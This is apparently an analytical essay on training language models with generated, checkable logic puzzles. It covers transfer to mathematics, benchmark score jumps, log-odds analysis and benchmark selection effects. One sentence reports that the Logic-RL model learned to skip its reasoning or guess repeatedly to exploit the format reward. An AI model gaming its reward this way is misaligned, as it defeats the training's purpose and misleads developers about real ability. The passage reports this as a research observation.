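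The Sudoku networks are weaker evidence for Wei's claim about training, because they learned mainly by comparing their digits with known solutions rather than from a checker's feedback. A conventional program can easily produce millions of Sudoku solutions, but many other checkable tasks have no program that can supply the answers.

Sudoku also has unusually convenient symmetries, which let researchers turn 1,000 puzzles into a million. *Ascension* has far fewer, because swapping its digits would break the sums along the arrows. The small networks couldn't attempt *Ascension* anyway, because they can't take written rules as input.

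## Procedurally generated puzzles as training environments

A program can make a Sudoku by filling a grid correctly and then removing digits, so every puzzle comes with its solution. This approach, called procedural generation, works for hundreds of other puzzles. In 2025 several research groups wrote libraries of such programs and used them to train general language models. The models improved sharply on most of the puzzles they practised. Gains on other puzzles and in mathematics were usually smaller, and the models may have made some of these gains only by learning how to present an answer.

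### How a program makes and checks a puzzle

Many researchers use knights and knaves, a puzzle about an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. The solver reads one statement from each person and has to work out who is who. *SortedRL* (2026), a paper on faster reinforcement learning, gives a training example with three people. In simpler words, they say:

- Michael: Ethan and I are the same kind.
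- Zoey: at least one of Ethan and me is a knight.
- Ethan: Michael and Zoey are the same kind.

A generator could make this puzzle as follows:

1. It picks a hidden solution at random. Here, all three people are knights.
2. It builds a statement for each person from templates. A knight's statement must be true under the hidden solution, and a knave's must be false.
3. It tries every combination of knights and knaves to confirm that only the hidden solution fits.
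4. It turns the puzzle into ordinary text and stores the solution for the checker.

With three people, step 3 has eight combinations to try:

| Michael | Zoey | Ethan | First statement that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Knight | Knight | None |
| Knight | Knight | Knave | Michael's |
| Knight | Knave | Knight | Zoey's |
| Knight | Knave | Knave | Michael's |
| Knave | Knight | Knight | Ethan's |
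| Knave | Knight | Knave | Michael's |
| Knave | Knave | Knight | Zoey's |
| Knave | Knave | Knave | Michael's |

Without Ethan's statement, the first and fifth rows would both fit, and the generator would have to reject the puzzle or add a clue. The generator can make puzzles harder by adding people or by making each statement more complicated. Each extra person doubles the number of combinations, so eight people give 256.

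In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on these puzzles with a two-part score. A reply in the required format earns 1 point, and any other reply loses 1. A correct answer adds 2 points, a wrong one subtracts 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one subtracts 2. A correctly formatted reply that gets two of the three people right scores −0.5, while a fully correct one scores 3. The researchers had to tighten the format rules several times because the model learned to skip the reasoning or guess repeatedly.

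A generator and a checker can supply as many training puzzles as developers want, but these programs can contain mistakes. If a puzzle has several valid solutions, the checker has to test whether the reply follows the rules instead of comparing it with a stored answer. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two checkers in Enigmata, a puzzle library from 2025, accepted only the stored answer even though others were valid. The researchers also removed Enigmata's crosswords, which contained made-up filler letters. *AutoLogi* (2025), which used language models to write its checkers, found errors in about 3% of its validation results.

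A language model isn't needed to solve puzzles that a short program can solve. *RLVE* (2025), which introduced 400 training environments, uses the example of sorting a list to explain why a model might be trained on such puzzles anyway. A sorting program is faster and more reliable, but a model that works through the steps itself might learn to break problems down, check its work and backtrack. The training is therefore useful only if these habits carry over to other tasks.

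### Scores on Reasoning Gym before training

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a free library of just over 100 problem generators, each with a checker. The largest groups are algorithms, with 32 generators, and games, with 18. The games include Sudoku, mazes, Tower of Hanoi and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. Other generators cover algebra, geometry, logic and ARC-style grids.

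Each generator has adjustable settings, some of which change the difficulty. Easy mazes, for instance, are 5 to 10 cells wide, and hard ones are 25 to 50. Other settings change only the wording. The knights-and-knaves generator can rename the islanders sages and fools, which makes the puzzle no harder.

At the hard settings, the reasoning models scored 63.5% (o3-mini), 59.5% (DeepSeek-R1) and 55.1% (Grok 3 Mini). The best of the other models, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 41.5%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 40.3%. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute the gap to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The models also differed in other ways, but the gap is consistent with skills from mathematics and programming transferring to puzzles.

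Models scored much lower at the hard settings than at the easy ones. For o3-mini, the reported drop was 71.9% in code, 33.8% in graph problems and 25.6% in algorithms, and DeepSeek-R1's drops were similar. Stojanovski and colleagues suspect that models apply familiar templates instead of reasoning robustly. However, the code category has only two generators, and one uses a deliberately obscure programming language. The "hard" settings also aren't always harder. Hard 4×4 Sudokus have 6 to 10 empty cells and easy ones have 8 to 12, while full-size Sudokus have the same settings at both levels.

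### Training on Reasoning Gym

Stojanovski and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They used the reinforcement-learning procedure from the four-by-four Sudoku example, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for the right format.

In the first experiment, Stojanovski and colleagues trained the model on several tasks from one category and tested it on another task from the same category. The score rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms, 6.3 in arithmetic, 2.0 in cognition (mostly pattern puzzles) and 3.3 in games. The game score started at zero, and they call the rise a sign of entirely new ability. But with 50 test problems and three runs, 3.3% is about five correct answers out of 150.

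In the second experiment, the researchers trained the model on one category and tested it on others. The figures are percentages, and a dash means the researchers report no result.

| Tested on | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Algorithms | 13.5 | 20.7 | – | 16.4 | – |
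| ARC-style grids | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |

Several of these gains are larger than those within a category. Training on games nearly doubled the algebra score, although the model stopped improving at the games early on. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that skill at satisfying constraints transfers from games to algebra.

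The model may also have learned something simpler, such as where to put its answer. The table counts only correct answers, but a checker may not give credit for a correct answer in the wrong format. Arithmetic improved by almost the same amount whether the model trained on algebra or algorithms, and so did cognition whether it trained on logic or games. We would expect this if format caused much of the gain. Format can't explain everything, because geometry improved by 22.3 points after training on algorithms and only 6.0 after games. Stojanovski and colleagues don't report results for a model trained on the format alone, which would have separated the two causes.

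Training didn't improve scores in every category. Scores on ARC-style grids fell by about a third after training on algebra or games, and scores on games hardly changed after training on algebra or logic. The falls were only about two points, so they could be noise, but they aren't evidence of a general improvement.

In the third experiment, Stojanovski and colleagues trained two small models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, then tested them on outside benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both improved by 0.5 points, less than half the standard error of either score. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Meta's Llama-3.2-3B rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. The training problems were themselves mathematical, so the Qwen result isn't evidence that training on puzzles improves mathematical ability.

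Adjustable difficulty also helped with training. To train a model to spell words backwards, Stojanovski and colleagues started with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever accuracy passed 70%. This worked better than mixing all lengths from the start, even on the longest words. Xie and colleagues found only a slight benefit from a similar schedule with knights and knaves puzzles.

### Logic-RL, SynLogic and Enigmata compared

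Three other projects in 2025 trained larger Qwen2.5 models. Xie and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft Research Asia and the investment firm Ubiquant, used one type of puzzle. *SynLogic* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used up to 35 types. *Enigmata* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) used 36 types, along with ARC's public training tasks and old competition mathematics problems.

Arrows in the table point from the score before training to the score after. KOR-Bench is an outside collection of puzzles that require little factual knowledge, and AIME is the mathematics competition from earlier sections.

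| | Logic-RL | SynLogic | Enigmata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions | 7 and 32 billion, trained only to continue text | 32 billion, already trained to follow instructions |
| Puzzle types | 1 | 27 for the smaller model, 35 for the larger | 36 |
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Imitation of DeepSeek-R1's correct solutions, then reinforcement learning |
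| Practised puzzle types | 19% → 89% | 2.8% → 44.4%; 1.6% → 52.9% | 12.6% → 62.6% |
| KOR-Bench | – | 11.6% → 48.1%; 10.9% → 62.2% | 54.7% → 65.0% |
| AIME | Up 125% in relative terms | 0.3% → 10.0%; 4.5% → 19.6% (2024) | 16.6% → 60.6% (2024) |

All three projects produced large gains on the puzzles the models practised. Xie and colleagues trained a small model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles, and it scored 89% on knights and knaves, compared with 42% for OpenAI's o1. The Enigmata model scored 62.6% on Enigmata's own test, compared with 59.9% for o3-mini. On KOR-Bench, which it hadn't practised, it scored 65.0% and o3-mini scored 69.6%.

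But a checker and unlimited puzzles weren't always enough for a model to learn. The smaller SynLogic model never solved any training examples of eight puzzle types, including Minesweeper, even after Liu and colleagues made the puzzles easier. The larger model improved across all 35 types, so the smaller one apparently lacked some ability it needed to start learning.

Chen and colleagues found something similar when they left three puzzle types out of the imitation stage. The model still learned Countdown, a number game, through reinforcement learning. When trained on a mixture of puzzles, it learned Light Up, a puzzle about placing lamps in a grid, only after imitating worked solutions. This supports ARC Prize's view that models need relevant knowledge as well as feedback. However, the Light Up result may be partly due to the puzzle's checker, which was one of the two that rejected valid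 answers.

### Transfer to other puzzles

The Logic-RL model trained on puzzles with three to seven people, but its score on puzzles with eight people also rose, from 1% to 67%. So it had learned a method that worked on larger puzzles of the same type.

Xie and colleagues also tested for memorisation. They took puzzles from the training set, changed one person's statement or the order of the speakers, and calculated

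memorisation score = accuracy on the original puzzles × (1 − share of those still solved after the change)

For example, a model that solves 90% of the original puzzles and 80% of those after the change scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. When Xie and colleagues trained the model to imitate its own correct answers, its memorisation score rose quickly, but its accuracy on new puzzles rose only slightly. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy much more, with little or no increase in memorisation. Both methods used the checker to identify correct answers, so the difference comes from how the training used the checker's results.

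Neither test involves a different kind of puzzle. The KOR-Bench gains come closer, although they look larger than they are for SynLogic because its starting models had never learned to follow instructions. Alibaba's ordinary instruction-trained versions of the same models, without SynLogic's puzzle training, provide a fairer comparison:

| Test | 7B: start | 7B: ordinary version | 7B: SynLogic | 32B: start | 32B: ordinary version | 32B: SynLogic |
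|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench | 11.6 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 10.9 | 54.7 | 62.2 |
| BBEH (hard reasoning tasks) | 3.8 | 12.4 | 8.0 | 3.3 | 17.5 | 25.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.3 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 10.0 | 19.6 |
| MATH 500 | 64.6 | 76.4 | 71.8 | 68.6 | 82.2 | 82.0 |

The KOR-Bench gains shrink from 36.5 and 51.3 points to 9.5 and 7.5 when the SynLogic models are compared with the ordinary versions. The smaller SynLogic model did worse than the ordinary version on BBEH. Liu and colleagues also took many of their puzzle types from KOR-Bench and BBEH, so the models had already trained on those types before being tested. They confirmed that no individual puzzle appeared in both the training data and the tests.

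Chen and colleagues found that too much training on puzzles can also reduce transfer. Adding more Enigmata puzzles to a late stage of training kept improving scores on Enigmata, but adding too many made the model forget earlier skills and do slightly worse on KOR-Bench.

### Transfer to mathematics

Xie and colleagues report that puzzle training improved their model's AIME score by 125% and its score on the easier AMC contest by 38%. These are relative gains, and small models without this kind of training have low AIME scores. A rise from 4% to 9%, for example, would be a 125% improvement. The researchers caution that their dataset was small and that they haven't shown the same effect for mathematics or programming at scale.

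The SynLogic models trained only on puzzles, yet their AIME scores were 3.7 and 9.6 points higher than those of the ordinary versions. Their scores on MATH 500, which has more problems, were 4.6 and 0.2 points lower. Puzzle practice may therefore have taught long, careful reasoning that helps most with hard problems, but it didn't improve math performance in general.

Liu and colleagues also ran a better-controlled experiment, in which they trained two 32-billion-parameter models for the same number of steps, one on mathematics and code and the other on mathematics, code and puzzles. Both had to present their answers in much the same format, so learning the format can't easily explain a difference in their results.

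| Test | Mathematics and code | With puzzles added | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBEH | 18.5 | 28.6 | +10.1 |
| KOR-Bench | 58.6 | 65.0 | +6.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 55.2 | 57.5 | +2.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 34.5 | 35.8 | +1.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 39.5 | 40.7 | +1.2 |

The puzzles clearly helped with tests that contain similar puzzles. The gains elsewhere are small, and the 1.3-point gain on AIME is less than half of one problem. But the second model did no worse at mathematics or code, even though it saw fewer examples of each in the same number of steps.

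The Enigmata results on mathematics are weaker than they appear in the table of the three projects. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 16.6% to 62.0% in the imitation stage, when half the examples were mathematics problems. It then fell slightly, to 60.6%, after reinforcement learning on puzzles and more mathematics. Chen and colleagues saw no benefit to general reasoning from training a model of this size on puzzles.

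Chen and colleagues did see a gain at a larger scale. They took the model behind ByteDance's Seed1.5-Thinking, which has 200 billion parameters and uses 20 billion at a time, and repeated its reinforcement learning with 20,000 puzzles added. Scores rose by 0.8 points on AIME 2024, 1.9 on AIME 2025, 0.4 on a harder mathematics test and 0.8 on GPQA Diamond. They describe this as almost a "free lunch". All four changes are in the same direction, but each AIME gain is less than one problem out of 30.

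### The contribution of training

In all these experiments, the puzzles were as easy to check before training as after. Scores rose because someone trained models on them. This is good evidence for Wei's claim that a reliable checker makes training work, and for the view that many puzzle scores were low because developers hadn't tried to raise them.

None of the experiments weakened the checker, so they can't show how much it contributed. One way to find out would be to compare training runs from before and after the repair of the faulty Enigmata checkers, to see how much those accidental errors harmed training.

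Earlier exposure is also hard to rule out. Xie and colleagues say their model had never seen their puzzles, but it could already solve 49% of those with two people. Web pages and books contain many knights-and-knaves puzzles, and reinforcement learning may have strengthened methods the model had learned from them.

Nearly all the models had between 3 and 32 billion parameters. Models that are already good at the practised puzzles may be harder to improve by a large amount. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that transfer could be stronger in large models, but one comparison with small gains isn't enough to establish this.

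*Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) reused the Logic-RL training puzzles, and *SAT-RL* (2026) used 1,901 Enigmata puzzles as a test. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* corrected Enigmata and trained on 161,213 of its puzzles. Anyone repeating the 2025 transfer experiments should use the corrected version, though scores on it aren't directly comparable with those from 2025.

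### When puzzles became targets

Language-model companies were involved in this work from early on. Five of the researchers behind *AutoLogi* (February 2025), which produced logic puzzles for training and testing, also co-wrote Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5. Staff at MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, helped create SynLogic. ByteDance's research division led Enigmata and helped build *KORGym* (2025), a collection of more than 50 games that supports reinforcement learning.

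ByteDance's experiment with the Seed1.5-Thinking base model is the clearest case here of a developer adding logic puzzles to a large model's training. The paper presents the result as a separate version, Seed1.5-Thinking-Enigmata, and doesn't say whether ByteDance used it in a product. By the end of 2025, Karpathy described training on mathematics and code puzzles as normal practice at AI laboratories, though he didn't list the puzzles.

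Laboratories' purchases reveal little about puzzles. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, estimate that more than 35 companies had started selling training environments, and say that coding environments are in the highest demand. Laboratories also buy imitation websites and office software to train models to use computers. An imitation website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. These figures come from industry analysts, not from the laboratories' accounts. The spending fits Karpathy's view that developers concentrate on skills that earn money.

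AI developers have little reason to buy logic puzzles, because Reasoning Gym, SynLogic and Enigmata are free. A developer could also add thousands of puzzles to a training run without any public record of it. A lack of known purchases is therefore weak evidence that developers didn't target a puzzle.

The libraries also cover several domains from earlier sections. Reasoning Gym and Enigmata both include Sudoku. Reasoning Gym can generate ARC-style tasks, Chen and colleagues trained on ARC's public tasks, and Enigmata has a small set of mate-in-one chess positions. A developer who uses one of these libraries to improve general reasoning could unintentionally train for several of the benchmarks in this area.

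Suppose someone invents a grid puzzle next year in which the solver places ships according to numbers along the edges. A model that has practised Enigmata's Campsite and Star Battle can already read a grid in text, count along rows and columns, and backtrack when a guess fails. Its developer could truthfully say the model never trained on the new puzzle, but the puzzle would still belong to a targeted family. The same is true of the pencil puzzles on which scores rose sharply around November 2025, six months after these libraries appeared.

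Practice on related puzzles doesn't guarantee a high score on a new one. In Reasoning Gym's experiments, training on some puzzles in a category raised scores on others in the same category by 2 to 12 points, far less than the gains on practised puzzles in the other projects. A new puzzle with familiar rules is therefore weaker evidence of general ability than one with unfamiliar rules, and how much weaker depends on which puzzles the developer used for training.

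## Why scores stay near zero and then jump

Scores on many of these puzzles and games stay close to zero for months or years, and then most of the rise comes within about a year. Steady improvement can produce this pattern if a puzzle needs many correct steps and a nearly correct answer earns nothing, so a jump in scores doesn't necessarily mean that models suddenly gained an ability.

### Forty correct steps in a row

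Suppose a model fills in a Sudoku's 40 empty cells one at a time, and gets each digit right with probability p regardless of earlier mistakes. If it never corrects a mistake, it completes the grid correctly with probability p<sup>40</sup>. The last two columns show what happens if it corrects some of them.

| Accuracy per step | Puzzles solved with no corrections | With half of mistakes repaired | With four in five repaired |
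|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% | 13% | 45% |
| 95% | 13% | 36% | 67% |
| 98% | 45% | 67% | 85% |
| 99% | 67% | 82% | 92% |
| 99.5% | 82% | 90% | 96% |

If the model doesn't correct its mistakes, raising its accuracy per step from 90% to 98% lifts its score from 1.5% to 45%. Gains below 90% barely change the score. At 85% accuracy per step, the model solves about one puzzle in 670, so it could improve from 50% to 85% and still probably score zero on a test of 100 puzzles.

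Repairing a share c of the mistakes cuts the error rate per step from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). If a model that is 90% accurate per step learns to repair four mistakes in five, its score rises from 1.5% to 45% without any improvement in its individual deductions. The jump then reflects a real change in ability, which may have happened quickly. Chollet and colleagues published an excerpt in which Claude Opus 4.5 flags a possible constraint violation in its solution and rechecks the grid. The table's figures are optimistic because they assume that a model never changes a correct digit to a wrong one, which the Hierarchical Reasoning Model did on an easy Sudoku.

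All-or-nothing checking can also make the learning itself abrupt. In the reinforcement-learning example from the first section, the model learned nothing from a puzzle if all sixteen attempts failed. If puzzles take 40 steps and errors go uncorrected, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time would succeed at least once in sixteen attempts on only about one puzzle in 470. At 90% per step, it would do so on a fifth of the puzzles, and at 95%, on nine in ten. A modest gain from some other source could therefore be enough to start rapid learning. This may be why the smaller SynLogic model made no progress on eight puzzle types while the larger one improved on all of them.

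Real puzzles differ in difficulty, which makes the curve less steep. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time on every 40-step puzzle would solve about 1.5% of them. If its accuracy were 99% on half of the puzzles and 81% on the other half, the average would still be 90%, but it would solve about a third. So the arithmetic explains a sharp jump best when the puzzles in a test are about equally hard.

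### The argument about partial credit

Researchers had this dispute about language models in general before most of the puzzle results were published. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Jason Wei, the lead author, later proposed verifier's law.

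Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come mainly from the choice of score. Their model is the calculation above with tokens in place of Sudoku cells. If the chance that each token is right rises smoothly with model size, the chance that the whole answer is right stays near zero and then rises sharply. They admit that token errors aren't independent, but the predicted curves resemble the published ones.

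Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea by having GPT-3 and related models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy jumped with model size when the answer was four or five digits long. They then scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct, and the improvement became smooth. When they added more test questions, even the small models did better than chance.

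They also looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. More than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, which give no partial credit. They then produced new "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks only by choosing strict metrics.

Nearly all the puzzle scores in the earlier sections are of this harsh kind, so a jump in one does not by itself show that the underlying ability jumped. The comparison with Schaeffer and colleagues' work is loose, because they compared models of different sizes, while the puzzle histories compare models from different years that companies also trained differently.

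In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei answered that people often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. He agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict when the exact-match score will rise sharply, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. He also gave examples, such as transcribing words into phonetic symbols, where scores still jumped under a smoother measure.

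Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object to the replacement metric because it can treat a large error as a small one. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 is only one token away but wrong by 7,000. They also point out that some of the smooth curves use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks unremarkable. Both points are fair, but neither makes the original inference valid. The BIG-Bench result in particular doesn't depend on counting tokens.

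### Jumps that remain with smoother scores

Berti and colleagues also review later experiments, some of which found jumps that remain even with partial credit. Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tracked the probability the models gave to correct answers on two exams. The models stayed near chance until their general prediction error fell below a certain level, then improved sharply.

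Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Even after seeing each fact thousands of times, the model memorised almost none of the biographies unless they made up more than a certain share of the training data. If the same is true of game records, this supports Dynomight's suggestion that a language model needs a large enough share of chess in its training data. Chess skill could then appear suddenly when a developer changes the mixture.

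Zhao and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits both sides. They trained 200 to 250 small networks at each size on counting and addition, changing only the random starting point. Near the critical size, each network either learned the task or didn't, and the share that learned it rose smoothly with size. A company that trains one large model per generation sees only one of these outcomes, so a success can look like a sudden breakthrough.

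Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transitions on twelve benchmarks when they compared thousands of published models. Averaging over many models would smooth out jumps that happen at different sizes, so this doesn't contradict the other results. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes during training that appear at the same time in several continuous measures, such as vocabulary use and word length.

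Real jumps in ability therefore seem possible, at least in small models and simple tasks, though none of these experiments studied reinforcement learning on puzzles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests checking that a claimed jump still appears when the metric, task subset or prompt changes, and ideally finding the mechanism inside the model. ARC-AGI-3 scores already look unreliable on the prompt check, since the same model went from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different harness.

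### ARC-AGI-2 in log-odds

Nobody has published partial-credit scores for the main ARC-AGI-2 results, but log-odds give a rough correction. The odds of solving a task are the share solved divided by the share unsolved, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

On the log-odds scale, a score of 50% is 0, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. Each unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where percentage points are hard to gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a similar model for its mathematics index, in which equal gains in ability add equal amounts to the log-odds of answering a question correctly.

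| Date | Model | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 (medium) | 3.0% | – | −3.5 | – |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 28.0 | −0.8 | 2.7 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | 23.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | 30.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 5.8 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

Most of the rise remains in log-odds, which increased by 3.6 in the seven months from May to December 2025 and by 2.1 in the next seven. The main change is that more of the progress seems to happen at low scores. In log-odds, the step from 3% to 31% is slightly larger than the step from 31% to 84.6%, although it covers only about half as many percentage points.

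The multi-step model gives a similar result. If a task requires many correct steps, the rise from 3% to 54.2% means that the error rate per step fell to between a fifth and a sixth of its earlier level, whether the task has ten steps or 40. All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden, but a fivefold drop in the error rate in seven months is still fast.

Log-odds can't show whether scores were really flat before May 2025. With 120 tasks, a score of 3% means three or four solved. A model that solves one task has log-odds of −4.8, and a model that solves none has log-odds of minus infinity. A little luck can therefore look like a large difference in ability, and models can improve while still scoring zero.

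Converting ARC-AGI-1 scores to log-odds makes the jump at the end of 2024 look less isolated. GPT-4o scored 5% and o1-preview 18%, a gain of 1.4 that few people noticed. The gain from o1-preview to the released o3, which scored 53%, was only slightly larger, at 1.6. The gain to the o3 preview at lower compute was 2.7, but OpenAI had trained that version on ARC tasks. These numbers are rough, because GPT-4o's score is based on about five solved tasks.

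Every scale affects how large an improvement looks. In the 40-step calculation, going from 90% to 95% per step adds 2.3 to the log-odds of completing all the steps, while going from 99% to 99.5% adds only 0.8, although both changes halve the error rate per step. The forum post *General capability* says more generally that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in capability, or the reverse. The later slowdown on ARC-AGI-2 could therefore be partly an effect of the scale.

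### How designers choose puzzles

Scores on a new benchmark start low partly because its designers want them to. Epoch AI lists low initial scores among the reasons its chess puzzles are useful, and says it can generate harder ones as models improve. Wang and colleagues collected Sudoku-Extreme because existing puzzles were too easy. Tests also rarely become well known if models already score 90% on them.

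Suppose a designer writes 1,000 puzzles, tries them on the best current model, and keeps only the 500 that it fails. That model scores zero on the new benchmark, although it solved half of the original puzzles. A slightly better model then solves 600 of the original 1,000. At least 100 of those must be among the 500 that the designer kept, so a ten-point improvement on the original puzzles raises the benchmark score from zero to at least 20%.

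Chance makes this worse. If the first model failed some puzzles through bad luck, it would solve a few of them on a second try, and its score would rise even though the model hadn't improved. Designers who select puzzles by how well people solve them, as ARC Prize did for ARC-AGI-2, avoid the crudest form of the problem, but they still have an incentive to look for kinds of puzzles that models tend to fail.

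People are also more likely to hear about benchmarks whose scores jumped, because a rise from 3% to 90% gets into launch announcements and a score that stays at 3% usually doesn't. A collection of famous benchmarks will therefore include many with a low start and a steep rise, even if scores on most checkable puzzles improve slowly. For this reason, the cases in the earlier sections can't show how common jumps are.

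### NetHack and Earthborne Rangers

NetHack's scoring, by contrast, gives partial credit. The player explores a randomly generated dungeon, and mastering the game can take people years. *Balrog* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) includes it in a benchmark of six games for language models. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG*, the NetHack score depends on how deep the model gets, out of 50 dungeon levels, and on the experience level its character reaches, out of 30. A program can read both numbers directly, so checking is easy.

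At the launch in November 2024, GPT-4o had the best overall score, 32% across the six games. The Decoder's *AI models stumble in complex game tests, scoring low across the board* reports that it scored 78% on BabyAI, a set of simple navigation tasks, and 33% on Crafter, a survival game. Paglieri and colleagues single out NetHack as a game that models struggled with. A model gets credit for each level it reaches in NetHack, so a harsh metric can't explain the difficulty. But a game can last thousands of moves, and one bad decision can kill the character, so the 40-step problem still affects how far the model gets.

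These results predate the large gains on ARC, so they don't show that NetHack has resisted newer models. More recent evidence comes from Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game with 21 objectives. As of July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had found little evidence that models learned from playing it repeatedly. By then, Opus 5 had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2. A game can therefore have clear rules and a score that gives partial credit, yet still require a skill that models lack. Here, that skill seems to be learning from earlier games, which the ARC-AGI-2 format doesn't test.

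### Reasoning models and common timing

If the jumps had one cause, we would expect many of them to come at about the same time. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, going from about eight points a year to about 15. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and that length began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

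OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that September, five months after the index's turning point. The gap may not mean much, because Epoch AI's method looks for a single break, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous. It later fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and found that the best reasoning models gained 14 points a year, compared with six for the others. But Epoch AI counted every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so this partly compares later years with earlier ones.

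The puzzle scores match this timing only loosely. The o3 preview and the first models that could beat a random chess player appeared within months of o1. The steep rises on ARC-AGI-2 and pencil puzzles came about a year later, and those on ARC-AGI-3 came in the summer of 2026. Improvement in a single ability could still produce this staggered pattern. A model needs 98.3% accuracy per step to solve half of a set of 40-step puzzles, but 99.7% for 200-step puzzles, so scores on longer puzzles would jump later even if accuracy rose steadily.

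A rough comparison with Epoch AI's index suggests that the rise in ARC-AGI-2 scores, measured in log-odds, is fairly consistent with general progress. Between o3 and GPT-5.2 Pro, the index rose by 8.0 points and the log-odds by 3.6, or 0.45 per point. Between GPT-5.2 Pro and Opus 5, the index rose by 6.5 points and the log-odds by 2.1, or 0.32 per point. ARC-AGI-3 scores fit less well. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 are almost level on the index, at 161.1 and 161.6, but they scored 7.78% and 30.16% on the games. Practice on similar tasks or the disputed interface may also explain this gap.

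The jumps happened at roughly the same time, which suggests that they share causes in how companies built models from 2024 onwards. But we can't tell from the timing whether the shared cause was better general reasoning or training aimed at many checkable tasks at once. Epoch AI notes that more computing per answer, more reinforcement learning and models that write out their reasoning all came within a few months of each other. In 2025 laboratories also began to report ARC scores, and researchers released large puzzle libraries.

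Epoch AI's April 2026 report has the same difficulty. Progress sped up on three of its four measures, but all three concentrate on mathematics and programming. Epoch AI found no speedup on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives models five attempts, without outside tools, to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on this setup. If so, the result is a small piece of evidence that targeting contributed to the speedup on the other measures, because WeirdML solutions are also easy to check. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend.
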